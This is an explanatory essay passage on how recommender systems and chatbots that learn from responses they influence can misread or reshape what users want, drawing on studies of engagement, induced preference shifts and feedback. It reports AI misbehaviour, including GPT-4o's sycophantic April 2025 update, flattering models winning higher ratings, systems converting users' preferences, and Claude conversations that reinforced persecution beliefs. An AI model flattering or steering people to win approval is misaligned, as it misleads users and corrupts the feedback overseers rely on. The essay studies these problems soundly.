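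The gym could test whether people would be glad either way by giving the sales pitch to a random half of its visitors and a plain leaflet to the rest. A year later, an independent researcher would ask everyone, including those who never joined, whether they were happy with their decision. If 80% were happy in both groups, their approval would give no reason to think that the pitch had improved people's choices, though it might still have helped some and harmed others. If 80% were happy after the pitch and 60% after the leaflet, that would be evidence in favour of the pitch, as long as the gym had not spent the year encouraging its members to feel happy.

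Even this experiment couldn't show which life was better for someone whose standards had changed. Colin may value fitness above free evenings now that he rows, but he would have valued the evenings more if he had gone home. If he would be content either way, without having misunderstood anything, he has no reason to regret joining, but the gym can't claim it gave him what he had wanted all along.

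## What happens when an AI system learns from responses it has influenced?

An AI system that learns from responses it has influenced can get better at producing those responses without getting better at giving people what they value. It may also change what people want, and then anyone judging how well it serves them has to decide which of their preferences should count.

Unlike Colin's salesman, who made his pitch once, a recommender system adjusts its influence after every response. It shows someone content, records her response, treats it as a sign of her preferences, and shows her more of whatever produced it. Her next response then depends partly on what the system selected for her.

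Suppose Maya opens a video app that starts by showing her equal numbers of cooking lessons and filmed arguments between strangers. She clicks on 10% of the lessons and 12% of the arguments, perhaps only because the arguments have more dramatic thumbnails. The app then matches each kind of video's share of her feed to its share of her latest clicks. After ten updates, arguments make up 86% of what she sees and 88% of what she clicks on. Maya's tastes haven't changed, but her viewing history looks like that of someone who loves arguments.

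An engineer could avoid part of this error by comparing click rates instead of total clicks. The gap between 10% and 12% would remain, and it might come from the thumbnails or from real interest. If watching so many arguments gives Maya a taste for them, the gap will grow. The app's estimate of her preferences could then become more accurate, because the app helped create the preference it is measuring.

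### Longer visits that are worth less

A platform that misreads its users can make them worse off, even if it only wants to make them happy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill it, but the guest may be hoping someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

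In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of a user's visit to a platform. Each item she sees has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self. If it does, she goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether she stays. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, it gets no value from further items, though they still take up time. The reflective self also decides whether she visits at all, knowing that the impulsive self may keep her there.

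These assumptions imply that the average number of items in a visit is

1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term counts the items her reflective self wanted, and the second counts the items she sees after it wants no more. The table uses invented numbers. Each wanted item is worth 2, and every item takes time that would have been worth 1 elsewhere.

| | p | q | Items per visit | Net value of a visit |
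|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive self | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Some tempting content | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| More tempting content | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More satisfying content | 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 | 7 |
| Very tempting content | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 if she visits | −4, so she stays away |

Longer visits would mean happier users if users had no impulsive self, and it would then make sense to maximise engagement. With an impulsive self, the visits in the third and fourth rows are the same length, but one is worth seven times as much as the other, so a platform that recorded only the length of visits could not tell them apart.

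The last row shows why rising engagement can end suddenly. In this example, as the content becomes more tempting, visits lengthen to about ten items, at which point they are worth nothing to the reflective self. If the content becomes any more tempting, she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

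A video can appeal to both selves, so the model does not imply that platforms should avoid everything tempting. Whether a change that raises engagement also helps users depends on which features of the content the platform changes. The effect of a design feature also depends on the content. For example, autoplay, which starts the next video without asking, does more harm when the videos are tempting but of little value to the user.

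This is a convincing account of how a well-meaning platform could fail, but it doesn't show how often platforms do. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Someone who opens an app after work to stop reflecting might disagree, and Sugden's doubts about an inner rational agent apply here too. The sudden drop in visits depends on another generous assumption, that users foresee how long they will stay. Someone who always expects to watch "just one video" might keep making visits that leave her worse off, so the platform wouldn't see a drop.

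### What it costs users to correct the system

Users can try to break the loop by responding strategically. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how much of a burden this would be. In one example, a listener wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Her reflective self decides whether to start listening to what the service suggests, and her impulsive self determines how long she continues. The service aims to keep her listening as long as possible.

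Suppose she listens to ten songs in a row whenever she starts on the singer, and to four when she starts on calm music. If she accepts every suggestion, the service has no reason to offer calm music. Her reflective self can't control how long she listens once she starts, so she can change what the service offers only by refusing the singer. She has to refuse more than 60% of the time, so that offering the singer leads to fewer than four songs on average.

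Each time she refuses one of the singer's songs, she misses some enjoyment, and she benefits only later, once the service has learned what she wants. For refusing to be worthwhile, she must plan over some minimum period, which Shirali calls the burden of alignment. If the listener plans further ahead than that, she can steer the service; otherwise, she ends up serving its objective. Listeners who really do want the singer also matter, because they influence what the service suggests by default.

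A small button could reduce the burden considerably by letting her signal that she doesn't want this kind of music without having to stop listening. Pressing it would take a little effort and bring no direct benefit. The effort is useful because people who are happy with the singer have no reason to make it.

The analysis assumes that the service correctly infers how each type of user behaves, then chooses the best response for its own objective. Real systems do this imperfectly, so a user might make sacrifices for weeks and see no change. Strategic responses can also mislead an observer. If a listener skips her favourite singer during work to influence what the service plays then, an analyst would be wrong to conclude that she dislikes the singer. Shirali cites empirical studies in which users did change their behaviour to influence later recommendations.

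### Predicting how a system will change people

So far the user's preferences have stayed the same. But a system that maximises engagement over a long period may have an incentive to change them, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. If the app has thousands of argument videos and few cooking lessons, it can keep Maya watching for longer once she prefers arguments. Training can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it, because it increases engagement.

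Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that designers predict such changes before they release a system. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. From each user's history, it estimates her current preferences, and the designers check these estimates by how well they predict her next choice.
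2. Simulate how the same users would respond to a new recommender, updating their estimated preferences after each simulated choice.
3. Compare the result with changes that the designers consider safe, and penalise the recommender for departing from them.

For the safe changes, they suggest using how people's preferences would develop with randomly chosen content. They then ask how much people would value the same items under those preferences. If Maya values an argument video at 8 now but would have valued it at only 3 after months of random videos, the gap is 5. A large total gap is a reason to investigate the recommender.

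They tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed everyone's preferences towards the same spot, and one that considered only the next choice did so less. By their measure, the long-term recommender was 35% worse than the short-term one, which was 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender still generated engagement.

This shows that the method can work if people's preferences change in the way the simulation assumes. Real people may not change that way, and the designers still have to assume how preferences lead to choices, because behaviour alone can't establish this. Random selection is also not a fully neutral baseline. If most of the videos in the app's library are arguments, it will mostly show arguments. The measure also doesn't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. If the app had taught Maya to love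 baking, the gap could be just as large. Carroll and colleagues accept that their 2022 method will penalise some harmless systems, and intend it as a cautious way to flag changes for people to examine.

### Whose preferences should count?

Even a perfect prediction of how someone will change does not show whether the change is good for her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a person's wants with a reward function that can change over time, including as a result of the AI system's actions.

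Their main example is Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 at first. But seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. Three exposures in a row are therefore worth:

- −300 if the original Bob judges all of them
- +100 if Bob judges each one as it happens (−100 + 100 + 100)
- +300 if the converted Bob judges all of them afterwards

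The exposures are the same in each case. A system following the first rule would leave Bob alone, while one following either of the other two would convert him.

A system that always goes by a person's earlier preferences can serve that person badly. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest, the system will try to win him back. Such a system can also change someone for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. The system encourages him to become one, and keeps doing so even once he is a poet and hates it.

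Later preferences have the advantage of experience, as Colin's did after six months at the gym. But a system that maximises later approval can use any means that will produce it. It would convert Bob even if it could act only once, because he would be pleased afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in the 2024 paper and find a serious cost to each.

| What the system tries to maximise | Main cost |
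|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, as the person judges it then | Can reward changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Everything as the person judges it at the end | Permits any influence that wins her over |
| Everything as she judged it at the start | Can lock in early preferences, and may still change her |
| Everything as she would have judged it without the system | Gives up on helping her to improve her preferences beyond that |
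| Satisfaction at each moment, while leaving her preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Often permits only inaction |
| Her next response only | Can reward clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Satisfaction according to preferences the designers have chosen | The designers must decide which preferences are correct |
| Only what is at least as good as inaction according to every preference she could come to have | May permit only inaction |

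They argue that existing systems already follow some of these rules, even though no one chose them. Recommenders trained to maximise total engagement resemble the rule in the first row. Training chatbots on ratings resembles the rule in the second, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Making a system plan less far ahead helps against some kinds of influence but not others. If results are scored by Bob's judgement at each moment, converting him is worthwhile only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. There is also a proof, for a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions, that a system planning far enough ahead will always bring about a change if people give higher average ratings after it than they could have given without it. Clickbait, by contrast, gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, and that loss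 counts against it only if the system plans ahead.

We can't tell from the ratings alone which rule is right. Suppose the system suggests piano practice to a teenager, who rates it at −100 until she has learned to enjoy it and at +100 afterwards. The arithmetic is the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would approve of influencing the teenager and object to influencing Bob. The cases differ in how the influence works and whether the change is good for the person, and neither appears in the ratings.

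### Does the cautious rule allow anything?

The last rule in the table is meant to avoid favoring one of a person's possible selves over another. It permits an action only if none of those selves would be worse off, by their own standards, than if the system had done nothing. If several actions pass, it excludes any that could be replaced by another that is better for at least one self and worse for none. A system could fix a broken video link for Bob, since both versions of him would be glad of it or indifferent. But it couldn't show him conspiracy content, because the original Bob would object.

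Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise this rule for often recommending inaction in practice. They argue that doing nothing always passes the test because it leaves people's preferences unchanged. This explanation isn't quite right, because people can change without AI. Inaction passes only because the rule compares every option with inaction. The rule also doesn't prefer inaction when every possible self would accept something better.

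Their conclusion is still plausible. Over several years a person could come to hold a huge variety of preferences, and almost anything useful would conflict with at least one of them. A language tutor, for instance, would have to satisfy a possible future self who thinks learning languages is a waste of time. Carroll and colleagues had already acknowledged that the rule may leave inaction as the only option, and suggested that this might be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all.

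Kanwal and Tran would instead let systems influence people within limits. The system would try to improve a person's well-being, but it could not create too much conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper values, or lead her to an outcome she would reject in hindsight. They also want to keep people's beliefs well grounded and limit manipulation.

These limits would allow the language tutor, but somebody would have to decide how much conflict or manipulation is too much, and measure it in people whose preferences nobody can observe directly. Requiring approval in hindsight wouldn't protect Bob, because once converted he approves, so his case would depend mostly on the limits on beliefs and manipulation. Kanwal and Tran's proposal, which they describe as a sketch, moves the disagreement from whose preferences count to which influences are acceptable. That is probably a better question,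 because people can often recognise deception or pressure even when they can't agree on which self should have the final say.

### When users approve of being steered

There is some evidence that people give high ratings to AI conversations that could lead them away from their own values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for three kinds of risk:

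- Distorted beliefs, for example when the assistant confirms a user's suspicion that government agents are following her.
- Distorted value judgements, when it tells a user who is right or wrong instead of helping her to work out what she thinks.
- Distorted actions, when it makes decisions for her or writes personal messages that she sends word for word.

They first examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe risk, that of distorting beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with fewer than 1% of those on software development.

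To measure users' approval, they used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the sample average. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it doesn't seem to result from people rating conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

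A conversation can have the potential for distortion without any distortion occurring. A user who asks an AI to write a message to her sister and gets a good one has reason to be pleased, even though the researchers might classify the conversation as risky. The higher ratings could therefore reflect real help, a lasting wish to let someone else decide, or flattery.

They also looked for signs that distortion had happened. Of the December conversations, 0.048% contained signs that the user had adopted false beliefs, and 0.018% contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. In the rated sample, ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they seemed to have made judgements or taken actions against their values.

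The low ratings are less informative than they look. The researchers often identified such cases by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and someone who has just told the assistant that she regrets following its advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The result mostly shows that people give low ratings when they already feel regret. If a user approves of a message, sends it and regrets it the next day, the company may only ever see the thumbs-up. People who adopt a false belief may never regret it, and most of those in the study kept believing it.

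The people who choose to rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. An AI model did the classifying, and more than 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. That is a lenient test, because a classifier that labelled everything "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". The comparison of ratings depends on telling mild from moderate.

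The ratings also don't show that training on people's preferences makes the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out risky replies. An AI model wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them, picked the best from samples of different sizes. If the preference model had favoured risky replies, it should have picked them more often from larger samples, but the share of risky replies barely changed. This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, therefore neither reinforced nor corrected the pattern in the users' ratings.

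### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI has described a case in which users' ratings probably made a system worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of honesty. They flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

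OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Training rewards a model according to several signals, such as whether its answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

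Before the release, OpenAI compared versions by giving the new one to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' response.

This comparison was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the company had used in training. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up ratings through flattery will probably get more of them in a test, even if it is no better. The testers' doubts were vaguer, but they were more independent evidence because nobody had trained the model to satisfy them.

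OpenAI did not say how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy, or how much came from the update's other changes, which affected how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something has gone wrong, and users' reactions in the first two days helped it recognise the problem. Its main remedies were to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings look good.

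### Teaching people how to respond

If a system misinterprets people's answers, its designers can improve how it interprets them or change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) try the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

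Participants in one study compared short stretches of a delivery vehicle's journey. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose one path collects a coin but moves away from the destination, while another heads straight for the destination but hasn't reached it yet. Someone who counts the points so far will prefer the first path, and someone who judges the quality of the decisions will prefer the second. Both people want the same thing, but a system that assumes the wrong method of judging will infer the wrong goal from their choices.

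The researchers tried three ways of bringing people's answers into line with the method that a system assumes:

- They displayed a score for each path, based either on points so far or on how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Both scores moved people's answers in the intended direction. This would be hard to do in practice, because calculating the scores requires already knowing the goal.
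- They taught people to work out one of the scores themselves. Both kinds of teaching worked when people then judged paths in the same task. In a new task, only teaching people to count points so far did, perhaps because the other calculation had tired them out.
- They changed the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly towards counting points so far. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

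Small changes in wording could also have unintended effects. In a version of the task where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked one group which path they would "prefer to start with". They hoped people would consider how many points the vehicle had gained and how promising its final position was. The question significantly shifted answers towards judging the quality of the decisions, but not in the direction the researchers had hoped for.

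Most interventions helped the system learn a goal that led to good driving. In one exception, people who had learned to count the points earned so far followed that method much more closely than the control group, yet the system learned comparatively poor goals from their answers. So answers that fit a system's assumptions better are not always better evidence of what people want. Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the experiment that displayed scores.

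The researchers could recognise success because they had taught everyone the goal beforehand. When people rate chatbots, nobody knows the right answer, so helpful instruction can be hard to distinguish from contamination. Instruction is helpful, rather than contaminating, if it makes people's answers depend more on what they want. In this invented example, some raters want quality A and others want quality B, and they all choose between a reply with A and a reply with B.

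| | Choose reply A, among those who want A | Choose reply A, among those who want B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 70% | 40% | 1.75 |
| Helpful instruction | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Contamination | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |

Both changes make people who want A more likely to choose it, so a researcher who studied only those people would think both had worked. The contaminating instruction also makes nearly everyone else choose A, so the choice shows almost nothing about what a person wants. In each vehicle task, everyone had the same goal, so the experiments couldn't test for this effect. Future researchers could assign opposite goals to two random groups, give both the same instruction, and check whether the groups' answers move further apart.

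Asking chatbot raters to check the facts before choosing would probably pass such a test, because it helps people who care about accuracy notice errors and leaves others free to choose for different reasons. Telling raters to prefer the more confident-sounding reply would fail. Even without instructions, raters may not report only their own preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

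It can be reasonable to tell raters what to value. After an episode like the one in April 2025, a company might tell its raters to reject flattering replies, and its chatbot might well improve. But the ratings would then show how well the raters had applied the company's standard, so the company couldn't cite them as evidence that people dislike flattery.

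## Which signals still say something about values?

A response reveals the most about someone's values when the persuader wasn't trying to produce it, or would have struggled to produce it in someone without those values. Refusing under pressure can meet this standard, as can coming back long after the pressure has ended. But a persuader who knows which signals an observer trusts can try to produce those too.

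Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, compare the signals that recommender systems use, such as clicks and likes, on three properties:

- Value-faithfulness is how much more often people respond to something they value highly than to something they value less.
- Strategy-robustness is how costly it is for the people who make the content to raise the response without improving the content.
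- Noise is the error in predicting the response, which tends to be larger when the response is rare.

In their model, if nobody manipulates the signals, the best weight for each one is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by its noise variance. If likes are three times as faithful as clicks but have six times the noise variance, they should get half the weight. Platforms have made this trade-off in different ways. YouTube shifted from views towards likes and dislikes to discourage clickbait, while Netflix came to rely less on ratings and more on what people watched, because it had more viewing data.

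### Going against the push

Goldin and Reck showed that choices against a frame can reveal preferences, and these choices are informative about individuals as well as groups. Jun and Lee sort people in much the same way. If a message never puts anyone off, someone who refuses after hearing it can't be persuaded by that message, and someone who says yes without hearing it is already persuaded. Someone who says yes after hearing it could have been already persuaded or won over by the message.

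In the identity-theft experiment, an observer can be fairly confident that people who refused the plan despite the aggressive screens didn't want it on those terms, but less confident about what the people who accepted it wanted.

The main weakness is reactance. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, point out that overly forceful or manipulative messages may provoke resistance, so the assumption that nobody reacts against the push is least safe when the push is strong. A persuader can also disguise the direction of the push. For example, a seller may warn on a sales page that "this course isn't for everyone" in order to make people apply. Their applications would then look like choices against the push, even though they were what the seller wanted.

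### What people do after the push ends

People who give in to persuasion can change course once it ends. Responses to home energy reports, for example, can fade quickly. These letters compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save energy. Allcott and Rogers (2012), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, found that households used less energy within days of each of their first few reports, but that these responses decayed rapidly over the following months. A researcher who looked only at the first week would have overestimated the lasting change. But the decay doesn't show that people were indifferent to saving energy, since they may have cared and forgotten.

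Cancellations and refunds are useful for the same reason, if they are easy to get. People who cancel have usually decided to, but those who stay may have forgotten they are paying. A company can also hide the cancellation option or make refunds tedious to claim, then cite the low numbers as evidence that customers are satisfied.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose using return visits to separate impulse from utility, by which they mean how far content serves a person's long-term goals. They assume that each visit to a platform makes another visit more likely for a while. Some of this effect comes from impulse and fades quickly, and the rest comes from utility and fades slowly. The rate at which a person visits at any moment is a constant base rate plus, for each earlier visit,

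α₁β₁e^(−β₁d) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂d)

where d is the time since that visit. The first part is impulse and the second is utility. Each α is the average number of further visits that a visit directly triggers in that way, and each β is how fast the effect fades, with β₁ greater than β₂.

Suppose time is measured in days, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. On average, a tempting session triggers 0.4 further visits through impulse and 0.1 through utility, and a useful session does the reverse. Each triggers half a visit in total, so counting the visits would not distinguish them. But only 9% of the visits triggered by the tempting session come more than a day later, compared with 30% for the useful one.

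Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, an observer can recover both parts if they fade at different speeds. The proof also assumes that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user returned in the past. This is a serious restriction, because a company would violate the assumption by saving its most tempting videos for people who have stayed away for a week.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. When impulse faded as slowly as utility, the estimates of what the user wanted were very poor. That test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each for a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce as much data. The estimates improve with more data, so a rougher answer might need much less. They also suggest pooling users who behave alike, but the result would then describe a group rather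 than an individual.

The model leaves out long-term addiction, and a persuader could also sustain an impulse with notifications or rewards for daily use. Still, return visits are probably a better guide to values than time spent in one session, because a tempting session can bring users back only if its effect lasts after they close the app.

Flattery is a harder problem because it may bring people back without any reminder. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again, although they were less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The study measured people's intentions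 to return rather than actual visits, and some of the 13% may reflect dislike of the critical model.

The absence of regret is also weak evidence. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, users who sent messages Claude had drafted often regretted it immediately, but most of those who adopted false beliefs kept them, even though some had ended relationships as a result. This may be partly because a hurt or angry reply shows the sender that something has gone wrong, whereas a conspiracy theorist can interpret almost any event as confirmation.

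### Paying for the influence, or to avoid it

An observer can also ask what people would pay to receive a message or to avoid it. Allcott and Kessler (2019) did this with home energy reports in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*. According to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, about 9,960 households in New York State received up to four reports over one winter. A survey then offered them choices, such as one between a $10 cheque and a $9 cheque plus four more reports the next winter. Anyone who chose the reports valued them at $1 or more. Other choices let people give up money to avoid the reports, and the utility company acted on the answers.

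On average, households would pay about $2.80 for another year of energy reports. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34% preferred not to receive them even for free. Data on energy use alone would have made the programme look successful without showing that a third of households didn't want it.

Households saved energy worth about $2.10 more than they would pay for the reports. Allcott and Kessler attribute the gap to the money, time, discomfort and guilt that saving energy involved. Ignoring these burdens would have overstated the reports' benefit to society almost fourfold.

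Allcott and Kessler asked people who had already received the reports how much they would pay for them, because these people knew what they were buying. This is sensible, but the reports might have influenced their answers. When the survey reminded people that the reports compared them with their neighbours, the average amount they would pay fell by $0.69, so even this measure depends on how the reports are described. Heavier energy users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel pressured or guilty.

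An observer can get similar evidence without asking for a price, by seeing whether people go out of their way to avoid persuasion. According to Allcott and Kessler's 2016 draft, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier studied whether people avoided opportunities to donate and concluded that door-to-door fundraising can make people worse off overall, even when it raises money for charity. Someone who donates at the door may therefore have preferred that the fundraiser not call.

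A persuader can easily inflate the amount people will pay to avoid a message. A company that sells an advert-free version of its app, for example, has a reason to make the adverts more irritating. Income also affects the amount, since $9 is a bigger sacrifice for some households than for others. And willingness to pay measures how much people value the message, which can differ from how much they value what it promotes. Someone who cares deeply about saving energy might pay nothing for the reports because she already follows all their advice.

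### When persuaders want opposite things

If two persuaders push in opposite directions, their effects may cancel out. The earlier model of choice then becomes

log-odds(yes) = b(u + s₁p₁ − s₂p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the strengths of the pushes for and against, and s₁ and s₂ are the person's susceptibility to each. If the pushes are equally strong and she is equally susceptible to both, only u, the value she places on the offer, is left. This holds whether she is easily swayed or not, so the observer doesn't need to know how susceptible she is.

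Milli, Pierson and Garg reach a similar result for two producers competing for one user's attention. Both do best by putting equal effort into manipulation, so the user is as likely to see the better item as if neither had manipulated them. But the model assumes that manipulation is equally hard for both producers. In a real campaign, one side often has more money or an easier case to exaggerate.

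The experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows how much similar people's views can differ after opposed influences. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to the critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Each person talked to only one model, so the experiment can't show what they would have thought after hearing both. There was also no group that talked to neither, so we don't know which model influenced people more. Still, if someone wants to apologise after an AI has told her she did nothing wrong, that is fairly good evidence that she thinks she owes an apology.

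This signal fails if the opposition is a sham. A company could choose a feeble opponent, or write both sides of the argument itself.

### What people say and what they click

What people say they want to see may differ from what they click on. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and reading time. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

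Users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences are small, but Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that people preferred the algorithm's selection of political tweets, when they said they liked it slightly less. The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger and more hostility towards the other political side.

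Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's tweets by that person's stated preferences. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, but it was about as hostile towards that side as the algorithm's selection. People may sincerely want to read attacks on their opponents, so a stated preference isn't necessarily a more admirable one. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included more civil tweets from the other side.

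What people say can also be influenced. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the flattering model's replies 9% higher in quality, and flattery can raise thumbs-up ratings too. Twitter's algorithm affects which accounts people discover and follow, and may in time affect the opinions they report. A platform could also raise its scores by asking for ratings just after an enjoyable video. Stated preferences are most useful when someone other than the platform asks for them, at times the platform doesn't control.

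### Preferences about one's own preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, including how they are formed or changed. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, use it to distinguish four attitudes:

| | Likes the content | Dislikes the content |
|---|---|---|
| Is glad to feel this way | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
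| Wishes she felt otherwise | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

A recommender that uses only data on clicks can't distinguish pleasures people feel guilty about from those they approve of. Ashton and Franklin argue that this matters most when a system changes what people want. Someone who dislikes mushrooms may wish she liked them, but the penalty Carroll and colleagues proposed would still discourage a system from helping her like them. Ashton and Franklin say the system needs information about what kind of change the person wants in order to separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

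They suggest two ways to find out. A system could tell people how a recommendation is likely to affect them and ask for consent first, somewhat like film ratings that warn viewers about violence. It could also show people what it has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and ask whether that is right. Asking for consent would be difficult because the system would have to predict how a video will change someone. Letting people correct a mistaken profile seems more practical.

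In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence that these attitudes matter. They trained models to predict how much people "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read news articles. In an experiment with 6,488 new participants, some received the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, and others received the one they would ideally most want to read. The table compares the two groups, including only people for whom these articles differed. Apart from the first row, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale.

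| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received their "ideal" article also said they would pay 19% more for the service, though the payment was hypothetical and each person read only one recommended article. Someone who thinks she ought to read about personal finance may also think she ought to feel better off afterwards, so the ratings aren't fully independent of the question used to train the model. People enjoyed the "ideal" articles less, and it isn't obvious that enjoyment should count for less than self-improvement. Still, the results show that clicks leave out something people care about.

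Ashton and Franklin consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a burger restaurant might change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. They admit that a recommender could also try to change its users' meta-preferences, and that nobody knows how easy this would be. The safest approach is to ask people before the influence begins and keep a dated record of their answers.

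### Asking again after explaining the tactic

Informed reconsideration comes closest to measuring endorsement. The observer explains how the persuasion worked and what the alternatives are, then lets the person change her mind without penalty. The confirmation screens that Bogliacino and colleagues tested made no significant difference, but they mostly summarised the choice and did not explain how the design had steered people.

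People can't be expected to notice on their own that a model is flattering them. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants mentioned objectivity about as often when describing the flattering model as the critical one. At the end, the researchers told everyone which version they had used. Asking participants to rate the model again at that point would be a simple test of whether their approval depended on not knowing this.

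As with Colin's gym, whoever gives the explanation can bias the answer. In the earlier example of a strong push, 190 people who valued a product and 400 who didn't accepted it, so 32% of those who accepted it valued it. Suppose an independent adviser then explains the tactic, and 90% of the people who value the product keep it, along with 25% of the others. Of those who keep it, 63% value it. If the company gives the explanation instead and persuades 80% of the others to keep the product, while the share of people who value it and keep it stays at 90%, the figure is only 35%.

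The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied include an extreme case of this. Some users who suspected they were being persecuted asked Claude, "am I crazy?" They were reconsidering the belief, but relying on the assistant that had encouraged it.

Being asked twice may itself make people doubt their choice, so the observer should ask a comparison group to reconsider without explaining the tactic. Explaining the tactic to people who refused, and letting them reconsider too, would show whether the explanation helps everyone choose or just turns them against the product.

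### Which signals work for one person?

| Signal | What it can indicate | Main weakness | Data required |
|---|---|---|---|
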